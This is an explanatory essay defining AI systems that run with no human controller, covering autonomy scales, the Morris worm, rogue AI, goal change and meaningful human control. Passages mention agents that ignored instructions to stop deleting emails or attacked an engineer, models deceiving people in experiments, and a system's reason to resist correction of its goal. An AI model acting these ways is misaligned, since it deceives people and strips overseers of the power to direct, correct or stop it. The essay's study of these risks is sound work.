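# Intelligent AI systems with no human controller: what they are and why some rank them as the highest risk

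## What a free-standing AI system is

A free-standing AI system pursues goals capably after a person has started it, with nobody supervising it and nobody able to direct, correct or stop it. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine and cannot then interfere with it had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into it. Some researchers now think such systems would be the most dangerous that AI could produce, while others rank different hazards higher. Comparing these views requires a definition that separates free-standing systems from the many programs that merely run by themselves.

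Under the working definition, a free-standing AI system meets four conditions. It is intelligent enough to plan across varied situations. It runs unsupervised after a human starts it. Nobody can in practice direct, correct or stop it. It keeps running without anyone's continued help. A system that fails any of these conditions is not free-standing, though it may still cause trouble.

A system can count as intelligent here without consciousness or all-round human ability. In the broad sense common in the field, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, so even a thermostat is an agent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) puts the thermostat in the lowest of five classes of agent, which only follows fixed rules linking a condition to an action. Planning starts with what the paper calls goal-based agents,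 such as a robot that works out a path before it moves. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also makes planning part of its definition, describing AI agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which are settings where the same action can have different results. Its example is an agent that is asked for help with a conference paper and splits the job into steps unprompted, retrieving highly cited papers, gathering information on the topic and then drafting an outline.

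Supervision means that a person watches what a system does, whether or not they can intervene. A controller is a person or organisation that can in practice direct, correct and stop the system. Systems often have both, but can have one without the other. A guard who sees a runaway train on a camera feed is supervising it but has no control over it. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who is out for the afternoon is still its controller, despite not supervising it, because they can come home and unplug it. A company that legally owns a system but has no means of reaching it is not its controller. The people who build and deploy a system largely decide how much supervision it gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework for grading how independently agents operate, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so developers can make a very capable system ask permission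 at every step or let a weak one run alone for years.

Continued help is best read as anything people must do for the system's sake, such as renewing a server rental or restarting a program after a crash. It doesn't include generating electricity for general use, since nearly every computer depends on that and no system would ever qualify. Needing no continued help overlaps with having no controller, because a person whose monthly payment keeps a system running can stop it by not paying. But a system can lack a controller for a time and still need help. For example, an agent on a prepaid server whose password nobody has might be out of its owner's reach for a month, then stop running when the credit runs out.

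### Tools, supervised agents and free-standing systems

Free-standing AI systems differ from two simpler classes of system. One is the tool, which does something only when a person operates it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* gives calculators and toasters as examples of technologies that people use to accomplish their own goals. A tool can also be very powerful. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for developing what he calls Tool AI, which combines general-purpose systems at roughly human level with guaranteed human control. He expects such systems to transform medicine and scientific research.

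A supervised agent chooses the steps for carrying out a task while a person watches and can intervene. An everyday example is a program that books train tickets. Its owner asks for a seat to a certain city below a certain price, and the program searches the timetables, compares fares and fills in the forms. The owner can follow along, change the instruction or close the program.

There is no equally familiar example of a free-standing system, but we can imagine the booking assistant becoming one. Suppose the same program runs on computers its owner cannot reach, pays for them with money it earns by selling tickets, and cannot be found by anyone else who could shut it down. Its situation has changed without it becoming any more intelligent, so the same software could be a tool in one place and a free-standing system in another. This is easy to miss because people tend to discuss autonomy as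 though it were a property of a model, like its size.

Some systems are hard to classify. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an "autonomous tool", a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes engaging, accurate science books without trying to bring about any particular outcome. It runs without a human operator, but under the definition above it is not free-standing as long as someone can switch it off.

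### The Morris worm

The Morris worm is the best-known early case of a program that escaped its author's control. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. It spread between VAX and Sun-3 computers running versions of Berkeley Unix by exploiting known flaws in common network software and guessing passwords.

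Morris foresaw that several copies on the same machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he made each new copy check whether another was already present. Because administrators could block the worm by faking the presence of a copy, he also made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up on the infected machines until many became unusable. Cleaning up cost the affected sites between about $200 and more than $53,000 each. Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and fines of $10,050.

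The worm ran unsupervised from the start, and for its first hours it also had no controller. When Morris saw that it was spreading faster than he had intended, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help. Administrators brought it under control within days by disconnecting machines and repairing the flaws. The worm needed no one's continued help in the sense described earlier, because the owners of the infected computers kept them running for their own reasons, and losing any single machine made little difference while copies survived elsewhere.

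The worm fails completely on intelligence, and would sit near the thermostat on the scale that Adewumi and colleagues use. It had a short list of ways to break in, all written beforehand by Morris, and could not devise another once administrators had closed those routes. It could not recognise that its own copying was crippling the machines it depended on, let alone slow down in response.

If the definition left out intelligence, it would include every computer worm that has spread beyond its author's control, and a forest fire would nearly meet the remaining conditions. People ended the 1988 worm outbreak by studying a fixed program and closing the security holes it used, knowing it would not look for new ones. They could not count on that with a program able to plan, which is the main reason for treating such systems as a separate category. The 1988 worm also shows why "free-standing" should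 not be equated with "dangerous", since it did serious damage in a single night with no intelligence at all.

### Other names for similar ideas

The term "free-standing AI system" has no fixed meaning. Researchers use several established terms for similar systems, and each covers a different set.

"Fully autonomous AI" is probably the most common term, and it has at least two meanings. Mitchell and colleagues use it for an agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, and their table of agent types lists the system alone as in control at that level. Adewumi and colleagues use it for a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Neither meaning matches the four conditions. A program that writes and runs code without restriction inside a sealed test computer is fully autonomous in the first sense, but the person beside it can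 switch it off. A system that no one can reach any longer, but that still works on exactly the task its owner gave it, is free-standing even though it has never chosen an objective.

The term "rogue AI" also implies harm. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. A free-standing system too weak to do damage on that scale would not count. Others use the term far more loosely. In *Rogue AI is already here*, David Krueger (2026) applies it to existing agents that defied or embarrassed people. One kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop, and another published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Ignoring a typed instruction is a much weaker criterion than being beyond anyone's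 control, so a reader who sees "rogue" in a headline may need to check which one the author means.

Bostrom's closest term for a free-standing AI system is "sovereign". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he sorts advanced AI systems into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, pursuing objectives that may be very long-range. A tool, unlike the others, need not pursue goals the way an agent does. The guide *Superintelligence 15* notes that Bostrom sees only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A genie given a command that takes forty years to fulfil would look much like a sovereign during that time. The guide adds that an AI that held an office job and had no plans to take over the world would also be a sovereign.

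Unlike "free-standing", "sovereign" describes how a system operates and leaves open whether anybody could stop it. A narrower term, "autonomous AGI", is closer to "free-standing". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term for a system that its designers intend "to neither require nor accept further direction". This definition covers the absence of both a supervisor and a controller, but it applies only to deliberate designs, and in Arbital's scheme to attempts at a benevolent system. A system that nobody meant to release from control could also be free-standing.

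Aguirre instead expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. In its full form, it matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three. His essay also argues that nobody could control such a system once it was well beyond human ability, but this is not part of his definition. The free-standing class also includes less capable systems, because a system could escape all control while being mediocre at most things.

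In the European Union's AI Act, "stand-alone" describes software that is not built into another product, which has almost nothing to do with whether the software has a human controller. *Recital 52* describes stand-alone AI systems as high-risk systems that are neither products themselves nor safety components of products, and *Recital 12* likewise contrasts stand-alone use with use as a component. A program that ranks job applications for a personnel department can be stand-alone in this legal sense even if a member of staff checks every ranking.

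### Misalignment, loss of control and risk

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. Bengio gives the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to kill much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle to the goal and nobody had defined harm clearly enough. He compares this to the problem of companies. Society wants useful goods from them but tells them to make a profit within the law, which is easier to measure, and they then pollute wherever the fine is smaller than the profit.

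Misalignment is not one of the four conditions. A free-standing system might pursue exactly what its makers hoped it would. A thoroughly supervised chatbot might be misaligned in many small ways, but its makers, unlike those of a free-standing system, can retrain or withdraw it.

An AI system can become free-standing through loss of control, which happens when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system that they once could. A system can also be free-standing without any loss of control, if a group deliberately builds it to run beyond human control from the start, either because they trust its design or out of malice.

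The last distinction is between severity, or how bad a harm would be, and likelihood, or how probable it is. *Recital 52* lists them as separate factors to weigh when deciding which AI systems are high-risk. Ranking hazards by one can give the opposite order from ranking them by the other. For example, one hypothetical hazard would do 10 units of harm and has a 1 in 2 chance of happening, while another would do 1,000 units and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second is a hundred times more severe. But multiplying harm by probability gives an expected harm of 5 units for the first and 1 for the second, so a ranking that combines both factors puts the first on top.

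"Most dangerous" can refer to the severity of harm or its likelihood, and writers on AI do not always say which they mean. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI by what it *could* do, so his definition concerns severity. He acknowledges the objection that harm is possible but not certain, and replies that no one yet knows how to build sufficiently aligned systems and that the gap in power between such an AI and humanity could magnify even a slight misalignment.

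## Acting unsupervised and choosing goals

People use the word "autonomy" for two different abilities. Operational autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without human input during the task. Goal autonomy is the ability of a system to set or change its own final goals, those it pursues for their own sake. A driverless metro train has operational autonomy because it runs its route with nobody at the controls. It would have goal autonomy only if it could give up carrying passengers and choose another purpose.

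A free-standing system runs unsupervised. Whether it must also choose its own goals depends on which kind of autonomy the definition requires. The best-known rules and scales cover only operational autonomy, while a few definitions require goal autonomy.

### Working without human input

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023), where "engage" means attack. The 2012 definition ended with "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the update dropped the word "human", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

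The 2023 definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can watch and override but which do not wait for that person's approval before attacking. A weapon can therefore be autonomous under the directive even if it has a supervisor and a controller. US policy does not require a human "in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often claim that it does.

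The department aimed to make unintended attacks rarer and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive's list of possible causes, which includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyber attacks. The definition therefore depends on whether a person still takes part in choosing each target, not on where the weapon's overall goal comes from.

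The standard scale for cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), technically equivalent to SAE's J3016 standard of April 2021, sorts driving features into six levels. Level 0 means no automation. At Level 1 (driver assistance) and Level 2 (partial automation), a person still does some of the driving. From Level 3 (conditional automation) upwards, the system does all of it while engaged, though at Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system (high automation) can bring the car to a safe state without human help when something fails, but it works only in certain conditions, such as one district or dry weather. Level 5 (full automation) has no such limits.

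These levels depend on the role that designers gave the person, whatever the person actually does. If a driver using adaptive cruise control stops watching the road, that person is still the driver and the feature is still Level 1. The definition of a free-standing system, by contrast, depends on whether anyone is actually supervising it. If a company designs a system for constant oversight and then lays off the staff who were watching it, the system runs unsupervised.

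ISO/SAE also list "autonomous" as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Somebody still decides where a driverless car goes and when it runs. The standard calls an organisation that puts driverless vehicles into service a "dispatching entity". In its example, the dispatching entity for a fleet of Level 4 vehicles on a closed campus checks that each vehicle is ready, engages its driving system, and disengages it when the vehicle comes off duty.

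Scales of this kind are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts unchanged the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington.

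Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user's involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request at every level. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

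1. As an *operator*, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a shared plan and divides up the tasks, for instance giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback and preferences and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over directly.
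4. As an *approver*, the user deals only with what the agent cannot settle alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs permission.
5. As an *observer*, the user can read a log of the agent's activity but cannot change its course. The only control left is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

Because of that switch, an observer-level agent working as designed is not free-standing. Its user cannot correct it partway through a task but can stop it and restart it with a different request. The scale also allows a "user" to be another AI, so an agent that checks every step with a second AI could sit at the collaborator level with no person involved. That agent is unsupervised under the definition of a free-standing system, because supervision requires a human.

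The scale is meant to help developers choose a level deliberately. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, and that developers would have to renew the certificate if they gave the agent new tools or moved it to a new setting. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it failed, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on until it passed. This measures how little help an agent needs to succeed, but it doesn't show whether anyone could stop the agent if stopping conflicted with its plans.

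The same term can mean nearly opposite things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, compares the user-role levels of Feng and colleagues with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person who advises an AI that is doing most of the work.

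Even at the highest level of operational autonomy on all these scales, a person still supplies the goal. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, includes a level at which an application acts without human intervention even when errors occur. At that level, people can only decide whether to use the application and perhaps set it up, for example by entering a car's destination.

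### Setting one's own goals

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines autonomy in a much more demanding way. A system is autonomous if it can change "its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention" is called "automated". By these definitions, a Level 5 car and a missile that picks its own targets would both be automated but not autonomous, although the Department of Defense would call the missile autonomous.

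The word "or" makes the ISO/IEC definition somewhat broader than goal autonomy. For example, a program built to translate contracts might begin advising people on whether to sign them, still aiming to be useful to its customers. It would be autonomous under the standard if it made this change without outside control or oversight, because its domain of use would have changed even though its goal had not.

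*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) classes the ISO/IEC definition among those that equate autonomy with the absence of human oversight, and contrasts these with definitions based on acting in and adapting to a complex environment. It therefore grades supervision and capability separately, which is sensible. But the ISO/IEC definition also requires that a system be able to change its goal or its use. A pump running unattended for years does not meet that definition, because it cannot change its goal or use.

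ISO/IEC calls the opposite of autonomy "heteronomy", which means operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. The AI Standards Hub, describing an ISO project on the controllability of AI, places heteronomous systems on a spectrum from direct control to no external control. On that reading, a system that nobody controls can still be heteronomous, rather than autonomous, as long as it cannot change its own goal or use.

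The standard's definitions of autonomy and of an AI system are also in some tension. ISO/IEC define an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so a system that replaced all its objectives with its own would count as autonomous but might no longer count as an AI system. A draft amendment seems unlikely to resolve this, because its summary in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), from the German standards institute DIN, mentions only new terms for generative AI.

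Adewumi and colleagues use three levels of autonomy from a 1990 model by Zeigler. A level 1 system achieves objectives that others have set. A level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They prefer this model to the six levels of automation used for cars because those levels don't cover systems that form their own objectives. Their term "fully autonomous AI" refers only to level 3 systems that lack responsible oversight.

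Adewumi and colleagues believe that lethal weapons would pose an existential threat even at level 2 if they had no responsible human oversight. Such weapons would pursue an objective that people had given them, adapting to what they encountered.

They also claim that agents have already modified their own goals, citing experiments by Meinke and colleagues on leading AI models. But in most of those experiments, researchers gave a model a goal in its instructions and tested whether it would deceive people to pursue it. Such deception is a serious problem, but it is weak evidence that a system can replace its final goal.

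It is easy to overestimate how far a system sets its own goals. A robot lawnmower might choose between mowing, recharging and sheltering from rain, but its makers wrote the list of options and the rule for ranking them. *Autonomous Systems* (2018), which defines autonomy as achieving goals without human intervention, includes this kind of choice among possible goals. A system can be very good at making such choices, and even invent intermediate goals that its makers never thought of, without being able to change the purpose they all serve.

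### Whether a final goal can change

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that an artificial system could have goal autonomy, which he calls full autonomy. He finds engineers' usual sense of "autonomy" oddly weak. In philosophy, the word has usually meant giving oneself the law, as Kant described it, which is also roughly the meaning of its Greek roots. An agent with this kind of autonomy might decide for itself to pursue knowledge or justice. Totschnig argues that such a system is possible in principle and does not claim that anyone can build one today.

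Totschnig is arguing against a view that he attributes to Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others, and which he calls the finality argument. It assumes that a rational agent judges every possible action, including changing its final goal, by how well the action serves its current final goal. An agent that changed its goal would stop working towards the old one, making that goal less likely to be achieved. The change would therefore be a mistake by the standard of the agent's current goal.

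Let U be a function that scores outcomes by the agent's present goal, and let V be a function that scores them by a proposed new goal. The agent compares the U score it expects from keeping U with the U score it expects from switching to V. Suppose U counts paper clips and V counts postage stamps. If keeping U would lead to a million paper clips and switching to V would lead to only a thousand, the agent keeps U. The extra stamps from switching don't affect the decision, because the agent would start using V to score outcomes only after the switch.

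Bostrom's well-known example is an AI that has the goal of making paper clips, becomes far more capable than people, and converts the whole universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering that goal. Some of these writers find hope in the same reasoning, because if people could give such a system the goal of serving humanity, it would keep that goal too.

Even if the finality argument is correct, it concerns only an agent's reasons for changing its goal, so it doesn't rule out a change caused by a software fault or by someone retraining the system. In unusual cases, switching goals would also serve the present goal. For example, if someone reliably promised to make two million paper clips in exchange for the agent taking up stamps, the comparison above would favour the switch.

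Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to focus on their family, so perhaps machines could as well. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with competing drives and no truly final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a clear one. The second objection is that reconsidering an absurd goal seems to be a mark of intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that this projects human habits onto agents that may think very differently. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force and considers the objections inconclusive.

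His main argument rests on the claim that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, partly because that understanding affects what the goals mean. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the paper clip AI must decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. The answer affects whether the AI should keep making them. Defining a paper clip by its exact alloy and dimensions would not fully solve the problem, because such definitions rest on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed caused burning, would have to decide what the order now meant.

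Totschnig concludes that reinterpreting a goal amounts in practice to choosing one. I think he overstates this. If a gardener told to pull up weeds learns that one of them is actually a rare orchid, he will leave it alone, but he hasn't chosen a new goal.

But the example also supports part of his point, because the people who gave the order could not have predicted from its wording which plants would survive.

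Totschnig argues that the validity of a goal also depends on the agent's understanding of the world. An AI with a general understanding of the world would know what goals are, and that a goal isn't binding on anyone unless some value or principle supports it. He infers that such an AI would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it given the values it recognised. A self-driving car cannot evaluate its goal this way, because it learns only about road traffic and so never encounters a reason to question that goal.

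The weak point in the argument is the step from understanding to motivation. An agent might know that nothing justifies making paper clips and still choose its actions by how many paper clips they produce. A chess program that fully understood why games matter to people would keep choosing winning moves unless something connected that understanding to its choice of moves. Totschnig assumes that a general intelligence would have this connection, but defenders of the finality argument can deny it. The ethicist Pär Segerdahl (2022) raises a related doubt in a comment on the paper. Totschnig faults his opponents for modelling future AI on today's machines, and Segerdahl asks whether modelling it on human general intelligence is a meaningful aim either.

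Totschnig makes a reasonable case that a general AI might revise its final goal, but not that it would. His conclusion that fear of a paper clip AI is "unfounded" does not follow, since a system able to revise its goals could also settle on a terrible one. Neither view is reassuring for people hoping to stay in control, because the goal they choose may not last if Totschnig is right, and the system has a reason to stop them from correcting a badly chosen goal if the finality argument is right. Some arguments that capable systems would seek power start from that second possibility.

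### Autonomous from whom, and in what

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study how artificial agents interact, connect autonomy to dependence, as *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) recounts. On this view, a system is autonomous from someone, with respect to something, rather than just having more or less of either kind of autonomy. A student living away from home on her parents' money is autonomous from them in what she eats and when she sleeps, but not in paying the rent, so there is no good answer to whether she is autonomous unless the question specifies from whom and in what.

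Definitions of operational autonomy often contain only half of this idea. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) defines an agent as autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for that task into a sequence of actions that fulfils the request, without the user's help. This definition specifies the task but rules out dependence only on the user. An agent could meet it and still rely on a technician to restart it every night.

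The relation can also change while a system is running. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* describes "adjustable autonomy", in which a system shifts between more manual and more automatic operation as it works. A drone might fly itself across open country and hand the controls to a pilot for landing. Whether a system is free-standing therefore depends on the time, as well as on the people and the kinds of dependence being considered.

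### Four test cases

The table applies these distinctions to a thermostat, a robotaxi, a loitering munition and a coding agent that a programmer leaves running over a weekend. A loitering munition is a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The cases are typical examples, not particular products.

| System | Operational autonomy | Goal autonomy | What people still provide |
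|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for one simple task | No | The temperature setting |
| Robotaxi | Yes, within its service area | No | Destination, dispatch, help when stuck |
| Loitering munition | Yes, if it selects its own targets | No | Launch, search area, kind of target |
| Coding agent over a weekend | Yes, until it needs an approval | No, only intermediate goals | The task, computers, permissions |

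The thermostat shows that operational autonomy alone does not make a system intelligent. It keeps a room at 20 degrees for years without anyone's help, so it is autonomous at that task, and it would count as automated under the ISO/IEC standard. The car levels would not be useful for describing it, nor would any other scale that assumes a complicated task with parts to hand over.

A robotaxi that works only in one city would normally be at Level 4. It steers and brakes without its passenger's help, but the passenger chooses the destination and the company decides whether it goes out at all. It may also depend on staff elsewhere, so an empty driver's seat is poor evidence that nobody is helping. These staff may advise a vehicle that cannot proceed, which J3016 calls "remote assistance", or drive it from a distance, which it calls "remote driving". In an interview published by SAE International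 (2021), the chair of the committee behind J3016 called these new terms one of the more important changes in that edition.

Whether the loitering munition is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 depends on whether an operator or the munition itself selects the target. If an operator watches its video feed and chooses a vehicle to hit, it isn't autonomous, even if it steers itself for the whole flight. It is autonomous if it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description and attacks any match, even if the operator can call it off.

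Suppose, though, that the operator loses the radio link after launch. Nobody can then supervise, redirect or recall the munition, although its classification under the directive stays the same. It is still not free-standing, because it follows a narrow routine and cannot plan across varied situations. But for the rest of its flight it is out of control in the ordinary sense, even though its operators chose its goal and never wanted to change it.

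The coding agent is the most intelligent of the four. A programmer might ask it on Friday evening to repair a faulty payment system and not return until Monday. If she has chosen to be its approver, it could reach a step that needs her permission that night and sit idle all weekend. At the observer level, it would look for a way around the obstacle and continue. It might decide to rewrite a database or build a testing tool along the way, but these are intermediate goals that serve the repair.

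Nobody supervises the agent over the weekend, but the programmer is still its controller if she can log in from home and stop it. If she can't but a colleague can, the colleague is a controller. So the time an agent spends unsupervised, which researchers can measure, is separate from how firmly people remain in control.

### The kind of autonomy a free-standing system needs

A free-standing system needs more operational autonomy than most scales measure. It must keep going from task to task without depending on anyone, including its owner, its maker and any technician who might otherwise have to keep it running. It must also have no controller, which no level of operational autonomy guarantees. The levels of driving automation for cars include an entity that dispatches the vehicle, and the scale for AI agents includes an emergency switch even at its highest level.

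An AI system can end up with no human controller without choosing its own goals. For example, a charity could set up a system to keep out-of-print books available online, and let it rent servers, repair damaged files, move the collection whenever a hosting company closes, and sell printed copies to cover its costs. Over several years, the system might spread the collection across many servers under different account names. If the charity then dissolved and the last person who knew the passwords died, no one would control the system.

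Nobody now watches the system or knows where all its copies are or how to give it instructions. It can deal with closures and faults that its makers never foresaw, so it meets the condition on intelligence. Its customers buy books because they want to read them, so it needs no one's continued help in the sense used here. It is free-standing, but it is still doing what the charity asked. It would be at level 2 on Zeigler's scale, and it would not be autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition if it could not change its goal or use.

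Losing control of the system could still cause harm even though its goal is fixed. If a court ordered a book containing someone's private medical records to be withdrawn, no one could make the system comply. It would keep restoring the book wherever a hosting company deleted it, because its founders gave it the goal of keeping books available.

Goal autonomy is not sufficient either. A laboratory could build a system that revises its final goal every month, run it on a single computer, and have staff read its logs and switch it off whenever they dislike the result. That system would be fully autonomous in Totschnig's sense, but the staff would still control it.

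## What it means to have no controller

The guard supervises the runaway train on the screen but cannot control it, while the robot vacuum cleaner has a controller even though nobody supervises it. Control consists of four powers: knowing, directing, correcting and stopping. Knowing means being able to find out that the system is running and what it is doing, in time to act. A person who isn't watching still has this power if they can open a log when something looks wrong. Directing means being able to give the system a task, or change its task, and have it comply. Correcting means changing how the system behaves while keeping it in use, for example by retraining it or withdrawing its access to a bank account. Stopping means shutting down the system and any copies, and keeping them from starting again.

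A controller needs all four powers in practice, not just on paper. Colleagues can share them, so that one notices a fault, another repairs it and a third can shut the system down, but only if they can reach each other in time.

Nobody can direct, correct or stop a free-standing system. A system can lack a full controller without being free-standing. For example, a government might be able to destroy the only building that houses a system but be unable to get the system to take instructions. The government would not be its controller, but the system would not be free-standing because the government could stop it. Knowing about a system differs from the other powers because a person can know all about it and still be unable to affect it. But nobody can deliberately direct, correct or stop a system without knowing that it exists.

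### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control but not on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any system under such control must meet.

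They first observe that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is part of the process but has neither the information nor the options to control it. For a better account, they turn to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who asked when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in danger outside may accept that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. His own mind keeps him indoors, but it does not respond to a reason he accepts.

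Tracking applies the idea of responding to reasons to machines, requiring a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, based on what would happen if the facts were different. A weapon's sensors track whether children are present at a target if they would detect children when some were there and would not report any when none were. The weapon must then act on the result as its commander's reasons require, for example by holding its fire.

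A system can have a good record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them accountable for its effects. This person does not have to be at the controls when harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

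A single person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, but nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

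Tracking covers one of the four powers, directing, and part of another, correcting, because a system that meets this condition changes its behaviour when the relevant reasons change. Tracing covers part of a third, knowing. It requires somebody to understand the system's abilities and likely effects, but not to be able to find out what it is doing at a given moment. Neither condition covers the fourth, which is the power to stop the system.

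The account leaves this out because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to know when people are responsible for a machine's effects, and they accept that a controller may be far from those effects in space and time. The loitering munition that loses its radio link could therefore be under meaningful human control for its whole flight, if a well-trained commander launched it where it could reliably tell its targets apart. But nobody could redirect or recall it, so it would have no controller in the sense used here. A system can also have a controller without being under meaningful human control, as when a technician can cut the power to a system that no one understands.

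The system that runs the charity's book collection in the previous section has no controller. It also fails the tracking condition, because it keeps restoring a book after a court orders it withdrawn.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who uses a weapon because it cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is guilty of whatever it does.

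### How a system can end up with no controller

The most direct way for an AI system to end up with no controller is for someone to release it deliberately. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, considers why someone might put a program in charge of a company and give up their own power over both. A terrorist might want the program to raise money or commit attacks. Someone else might want it to pay them its profits, praise their products online or harass their opponents. A rich person might trust a program more than a charity to spend a legacy as instructed, or might use it to manipulate their descendants in ways that the law on wills does not allow. Others might do it out of curiosity, as some virus writers did, or to avoid being liable for what the program does. LoPucki concludes that people will certainly launch such programs once the technology exists. This is a confident forecast,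 but only one person has to act on one of these motives for it to come true.

An agent can be abandoned without anyone making such a decision. A firm may go bankrupt while its agents are still running on rented computers, and its liquidators may look for buildings and patents but not for software. Owners can also forget about an agent, because it takes up no visible space and may cost only a few dollars a month.

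A system that runs on many hosts can lose its controller gradually. Each host's owner can stop the part on their own machine, but stopping the whole system requires all of them to act, perhaps at the same time if the remaining parts can replace those that were stopped. There may be nobody who has a list of the hosts. Each owner has a little control, but the system has no controller unless someone can coordinate them.

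A controller can also keep every formal power over a system but be too slow to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of aircraft collision avoidance systems, which steer a plane away from another that is dangerously close. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them in an emergency, because they have only split seconds to decide. They have almost no practical power to correct the system in those seconds, though they do for most of the flight.

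Dependence on machines weakens control more slowly. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, describes how people hand over mental work to machines and then lose the ability to do it themselves. Drivers who learned their city before satellite navigation can still find their way around it unaided, but are much worse at this in other places. Regulators have a similar problem, because machines supply much of the information they use to decide how to regulate machines. Gervais therefore considers a kill switch (any device for interrupting a system) necessary but far from sufficient.

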